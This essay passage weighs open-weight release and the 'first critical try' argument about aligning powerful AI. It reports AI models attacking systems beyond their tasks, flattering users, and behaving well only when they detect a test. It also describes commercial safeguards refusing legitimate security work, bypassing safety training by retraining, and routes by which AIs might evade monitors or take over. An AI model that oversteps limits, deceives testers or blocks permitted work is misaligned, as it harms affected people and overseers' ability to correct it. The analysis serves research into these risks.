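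With open weights, starting strict means publishing less at first. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, or follow a filtered model with an unfiltered one, but it cannot undo either release. Tse and colleagues argue for the same reason that a model should count as too dangerous to release at a lower level of capability if its weights will be public.

The asymmetry is weaker when a refusal does harm before it can be corrected. Willison quotes staff at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, who were investigating an attack on their own systems. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands for analysis, but the safeguards on commercial models blocked them, and a looser classifier a month later would have come too late to help. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves.

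### Delay

The simplest substitute for revising safeguards is to delay release, as Anthropic did before it released a model of Fable 5's class to the public. When an open-weight developer waits, other people also have time to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws that the model could find or getting DNA suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Tse and colleagues recommend judging a release partly by how well society could absorb the harm, so a model that is too dangerous to release at first could become acceptable as society prepares.

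A delay works only until someone else publishes a similar model. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at several months. A delay therefore gives the developer of the best open-weight model some time, but it gives a developer that is behind its rivals almost none.

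### The case for publishing anyway

Many researchers and companies accept most of this evidence and still favour open weights. According to Willison (2026), "almost every big name in AI", with one notable exception, signed public letters supporting open weights in July 2026. Sirisha Rambhatla, a TamperBench researcher, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that open-weight models "remain essential to AI research and accountability".

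Open weights make safeguards easier to study. Qi and colleagues could expose TAR's weaknesses within months because its inventors had published the weights. Outsiders studying a closed model usually have to guess at what happens inside it, as Wei and colleagues did with GPT-4. Tse and colleagues add that a hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company, and that speakers of languages that large developers neglect can adapt one themselves. Open weights also leave less power with a few companies.

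Defenders of computer systems have a more immediate reason to want open-weight models. In *open models open harnesses open security*, a letter to newsletter readers, the developer of an AI agent describes asking Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to review the security of the agent's code. The work stopped early with one model, and the other would have handed the task to a weaker model. The team finished the review with the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. This and the Hugging Face case are anecdotes, and Anthropic has since loosened Fable's restrictions on finding vulnerabilities. Attackers can use the same open-weight models, but they may also have a jailbroken closed model, which defenders who follow the rules do not have.

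*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights misses the real problem, because retraining can defeat the safeguards of closed models too. Some companies let customers retrain closed models through an online service, and researchers used OpenAI's to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. This is a fair objection to the idea that closed models are safe. But OpenAI can inspect the training examples, close the account or shut down the service, and a developer can do none of this once someone has downloaded the model.

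Whether releasing open weights is justified also depends on how much a new model adds to what is already available. In 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended watching for changes as models improved, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. That was before open-weight models could compete with the best closed ones, as Willison says Kimi K3 did in July 2026. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss support publishing a model that gives attackers little they didn't already have. But each such release raises the baseline for judging the next one, and Tse and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

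## What the record says about systems that must be safe at the first attempt

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer revise its safeguards, but other people can still respond to the harm. Some researchers fear a worse case, in which an AI becomes powerful enough to stop anyone from correcting it. If that AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend, people might not be able to recover from its first serious failure. Its developers would have to succeed on the first attempt, and developers of safeguards against jailbreaks have rarely done so.

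### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) must be safe at the first attempt. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Developers can learn from weaker systems' mistakes because people survive them. But Yudkowsky argued that developers will at some point switch on a system that could kill everyone if it were misaligned, and nobody could try again after that mistake. He calls this the "first critical try".

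He thinks researchers would work out which ideas for alignment succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He would also accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. But in his view researchers have only one try and little time, since he expects several other groups to be able to build such a system within about two years of the leader.

Yudkowsky doubts that practice on weaker models will be enough. Developers can only train a model on tasks where its mistakes are survivable, so its good behaviour has to extend to dangerous situations that were not in its training. Some problems may also appear only in very capable models, or "may recur after being suppressed by a first patch". His main example is a model that behaves well in order to deceive its developers, which tests on models too weak to devise that strategy will not reveal. Yudkowsky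 and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument for general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In a newer essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Yudkowsky compares the problem to space flight. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) NASA had planned for repairs to the Viking 1 Mars lander after launch. In November 1982, engineers sent it a software update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could never receive another update, and the mission ended.

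Another probe, Mars Observer, cost $813 million and vanished three days before it was due to enter orbit. NASA had experience from earlier probes, tests on the ground and an excellent grasp of the physics. Yudkowsky accepts that these helped, but they were not enough. He adds that a safe test of an AI differs from the real situation precisely because it is safe, just as lending someone ten dollars does not show whether you could trust them with a billion.

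These examples make the danger easy to understand, but they cannot show how large it is. Some commenters on the essay objected that the real disagreement is about how much of what developers learn from weaker models will still apply to stronger ones, which stories about spacecraft cannot measure.

### Failures that nobody sees

Developers revised their safeguards against jailbreaks because someone noticed the failures. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth examines what happens when nobody notices them. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that if this works for AI, humanity probably survives, so researchers should focus on the ways it could fail.

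One of Wentworth's examples is a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but the customers are no better off and the company stops finding out about the software's faults. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback has the same effect on language models. People can only mark down the faults they notice, so the training removes some faults and favours those that people tend to overlook, even if the model intends no deception.

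People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for the home. It works perfectly, and everyone builds one before anybody asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example, because its effects on people's brains became clear only after decades of widespread use.

GPT-4o's flattery is the closest case in the public record to the fault Wentworth describes, but users noticed it within days. The flattery might have taken much longer to find if the model had flattered people only slightly, or had flattered only a few of them.

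### The case for learning along the way

Paul Christiano helped develop the human-feedback training that Wentworth criticises. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try but denies that this prevents them from learning beforehand. He argues that they can build small models that show a particular failure, including deception, and test repairs on them. Later problems hardly matter if developers fail to solve deception, and they can study those problems once they have solved it.

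Christiano also doubts that models will go from safe to dangerous in one large jump. Developers can keep training a model as its abilities gradually increase, so no stage has to differ drastically from the one before. He expects AI to speed up alignment research well before it can overpower people. Still, he thinks no current plan is likely to work without a lot of iteration, and he worries that nothing will force companies to solve alignment in time, because they can sell useful products without solving it.

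The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that having only one try need not be frightening. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try if the water might be poisoned, but water almost never is. People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time. For example, the moon landing worked because engineers had practised in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough. On this view, the important question about AI is whether such conditions exist. Carlsmith considers it especially important whether AIs would actively work against attempts to learn about their motives.

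OpenAI has long defended a policy it calls iterative deployment. It releases gradually more capable models so that it can learn from real use and society can adapt while failures are still fairly harmless. The record supports this policy. No laboratory could have anticipated everything users tried on ChatGPT, and the flattering version of GPT-4o had passed OpenAI's own tests.

However, developers can learn from a release only about failures that happen after it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the attack surprised OpenAI, which said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

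The same attack helped persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to call for slower progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not deceive or plan well enough to teach anyone much about alignment. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show alignment failings, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

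Amodei's other reason is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. His plan begins with independent evaluators working inside each company with employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the speed of progress, and governments would seek a global agreement. In his November essay, Amodei still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

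Slowing development is the strongest reply for anyone who takes the first-try argument seriously, because more time would let developers make more of their mistakes on weaker models. OpenAI, for example, revised its biology monitors at least five times in about four months. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. The company later decided to delay one training run and some releases, a small step in the other direction.

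Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a more modest aim for early AGI. Even if developers cannot align a model on the first attempt, they might reliably catch and fix a misaligned one. This only works if they notice the fault and the model cannot stop them from fixing it.

### From jailbreak patches to alignment

The history of jailbreaks could support Yudkowsky's conclusion through an argument like this:

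1. The first version of a safeguard usually fails.
2. The first attempt to align a powerful AI is about as likely to fail.
3. Practice on weaker models will not remove the dangerous faults from stronger ones.
4. Developers will not notice the remaining faults in time.
5. Once a sufficiently powerful AI fails, nobody will be able to correct it.
6. Therefore, humanity will probably lose control of the first such AI for good.

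Yudkowsky does not base his own case on jailbreaks, so a weakness in this argument would only mean that the safeguards' history is not much evidence for his view.

### Premise 1: first versions usually fail

This is the best-supported premise. All ten first versions examined earlier failed, although a success rate of up to about 26% would still be compatible with that result.

A safeguard counted as failing after a single serious bypass, and none of those failures is known to have caused a catastrophe. Yudkowsky's test for alignment is far more lenient, since an AI could misbehave often and still not kill a billion people. The frequency of small failures may help predict the frequency of fatal ones, but nobody knows how the two are related.

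### Premise 2: alignment is as likely to fail as a safeguard

Jailbreaks set many people with almost unlimited tries against one safeguard. Suppose that each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success, which is close to the rate of serious vulnerabilities that testers found in some of Anthropic's classifiers. The chance that at least one of 500,000 attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500,000 ≈ 99.3%

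With a single attempt, the chance of failure is 0.001%, so a safeguard that looks hopeless in the other case would look nearly perfect here. If nobody is trying to make a model misaligned, its alignment may hold much better than its safeguards against jailbreaks.

A widely used model has many chances to fail even without an attacker. If it carries out ten million tasks a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks will occur about 100 times a day. A misaligned model could also act as a persistent attacker itself by looking for weaknesses in its developer's controls.

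Models already misbehave without anyone asking them to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's safeguards against cyber misuse were off, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

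The model was also pursuing its assigned task, though far too aggressively, which is very different from secretly planning to take control. The incident is evidence that misalignment can occur without an outside attacker, but it does not show that misalignment is as likely as a successful jailbreak.

### Premise 3: practice on weaker models will not be enough

If experience with earlier models counts as iteration, the first powerful AI will not really be a first version. The record is mixed on how much that experience helps safeguards. Claude Fable 5's classifiers benefited from work on earlier ones, but GPT-4's new skills created new gaps in its safeguards, and an old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's new model.

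The evidence from alignment is just as mixed. In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during several cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and the one at UK AISI to poor security and two alignment problems. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning, in which a model talks itself into a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in its reports on earlier models.

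Christiano could rightly point out that these problems appeared early, while models were still weak enough to study. Yudkowsky could rightly reply that they happened again even though Anthropic knew about them. Finding a fault in a weaker model is only useful if the developer can also make a lasting repair.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a powerful AI would have ten dangerous faults if its developers had learned nothing from earlier models. Each fault has a 90% chance of showing up in a weaker model, and each repair has a 90% chance of lasting in the powerful one. The developers then have an 81% chance of removing any given fault, and their chance of removing all ten is:

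0.81^10 ≈ 12%

If both figures rise from 90% to 99%, the chance of removing all ten faults is 82%. If both stay at 90% but only one in ten of the leftover faults would be fatal, the chance of avoiding a fatal fault is about 83%.

These numbers are invented, and real faults may not be independent. But they show why people who agree that developers learn from weaker models can still disagree completely about the outcome. Developers could learn to fix most faults and still leave humanity with poor odds, yet a fairly small improvement in reliability could make the odds good.

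### Premise 4: developers will not notice in time

A successful jailbreak leaves a prompt and a harmful answer. A developer can usually run the prompt again, change the safeguard and check whether the prompt still produces the answer. But a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of testing would pass that check every time.

Even failures that leave a written record can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 records of model activity and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August 2026, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a batch of records and found a fourth case, from January.

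Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using simple checks to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases of similar severity. A developer that knows what to look for can therefore search hundreds of millions of records. People missed the fourth case for about seven months, without the model having to conceal anything, because they had looked in the wrong place.

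OpenAI has tried to find failures before release by simulating how people will use a model. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* gives the method's median error as a factor of 1.5, so if it predicts 10 failures per 100,000 messages, the true number would typically be between about 7 and 15. The method cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It can therefore catch a habit such as flattery, but it would probably miss a model that misbehaves only when it gets a rare opportunity to escape its developer's control.

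The most direct evidence on how well developers can detect misalignment comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company did not know about. It based this partly on experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained misaligned models, and tests of the models themselves. It also said the argument could fail if a model's tendencies change suddenly as it grows, or if models detect tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

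In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

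This supports the premise more strongly than anything in the history of jailbreaks. If today's models are safe mainly because they are not capable enough, that protection will disappear as they improve. Anthropic's risk ratings may already reflect this. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible"; by August 2026, the company's rating was "low". The two reports covered different models and defined the risk slightly differently, so the change in wording is only weak evidence that the risk rose.

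METR's criticism does not mean that Anthropic's models are secretly misaligned. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but removed nothing. A review with more access might find better or worse evidence of alignment.

METR got much more access for a separate review in November, about the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. If so, a developer can pass its own warning threshold without realising.

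### Premise 5: nobody could correct the failure

If a "sufficiently powerful" AI is one that can stop anyone from correcting it, this premise is true by definition. The dispute is about whether such an AI will exist before people can defend themselves against it.

Carlsmith divides the danger into four cases:

| How AIs could take control | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|
| One AI does it alone | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any single AI |
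| Several AIs coordinate | Stop them from coordinating, and rely less on AIs to guard other AIs |
| Many AIs seek power at about the same time without coordinating | Hard to prevent, because a war or another AI's attempt could prompt them all at once |
| Many AIs seek power over a long period without coordinating | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

People could survive the last case even if any one company's model were not perfectly aligned, because they would have time to respond. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was recoverable in this way. But the defences in the table depend on each other. People might need AIs to guard against a dangerous AI, and those guards could join it.

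Yudkowsky answers that any such system of defences is also untried, and that if it fails badly enough, there will be no chance to design a better one. This is a good reason not to treat the defences as a way to avoid the problem, but it does not show that they would fail. Christiano thinks that an AI able to defeat everyone would come only after weaker ones had already caused serious trouble or greatly advanced human research. But he agrees that a takeover could be abrupt, and that people would have little chance of keeping control if very powerful misaligned AIs were running.

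### What would change each side's mind

The jailbreak record directly supports only the premise about first versions, so the rest of the argument depends on evidence that researchers can still collect. They could, for example, test whether developers can find hidden faults. One team would train a model to misbehave in some rare situation, and another would try to find the fault without knowing what it was. If the second team found 59 faults in a row, a true detection rate below 95% would be hard to believe, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. To support a rate of 99% in the same way, the team would need to find 299 in a row.

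Repeated success at finding planted faults would make it much harder to argue that developers cannot see what matters, while repeated misses would weaken the case for relying on iteration. But planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the test would be more convincing if it also uncovered faults that nobody had planted.

Developers could also predict, before training a new model, which old faults it will have, which repairs will last and what new problems will appear. Independent evaluators could then check the predictions. Yudkowsky compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had recipes that worked but could not say in advance what a new recipe would do. Accurate predictions across several large increases in ability would be evidence against that comparison, while a dangerous fault that appeared without any sign in weaker models would be evidence for it.

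If a model were found to have been deceiving its testers, both sides could cite it as evidence, the pessimists as an example of the failure they fear and the optimists as an example of catching it. The discovery would strengthen Christiano's view if a routine test caught the deception at once and the repair still worked in the next two models. It would strengthen Wentworth's if people found the deception by luck, after several revisions had only taught the model to hide it better.

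A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay describes the whole problem as a system going off course faster than anyone can steer it back. To assess Amodei's proposal, evaluators inside a company could record how long it takes to find a fault and repair it permanently, then compare that with the time between major increases in ability. Slowing down would be working if repairs became faster than the increases, but a company's promise to slow down would be worth little if its models kept improving faster than it could repair them.

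These observations cannot fully settle the matter, because nobody can safely test in advance how a model will behave once it is able to take control. A model that cannot take control has a reason to behave well that a stronger one would lack, so the most informative evidence would come from models that are close to having that ability. The case for learning along the way would be much stronger if METR reviewed a model capable of causing a catastrophe and still rated the risk low because of strong evidence about its alignment. In October 2026, METR's agreement that the risk was low still depended mainly on what the models could not do.
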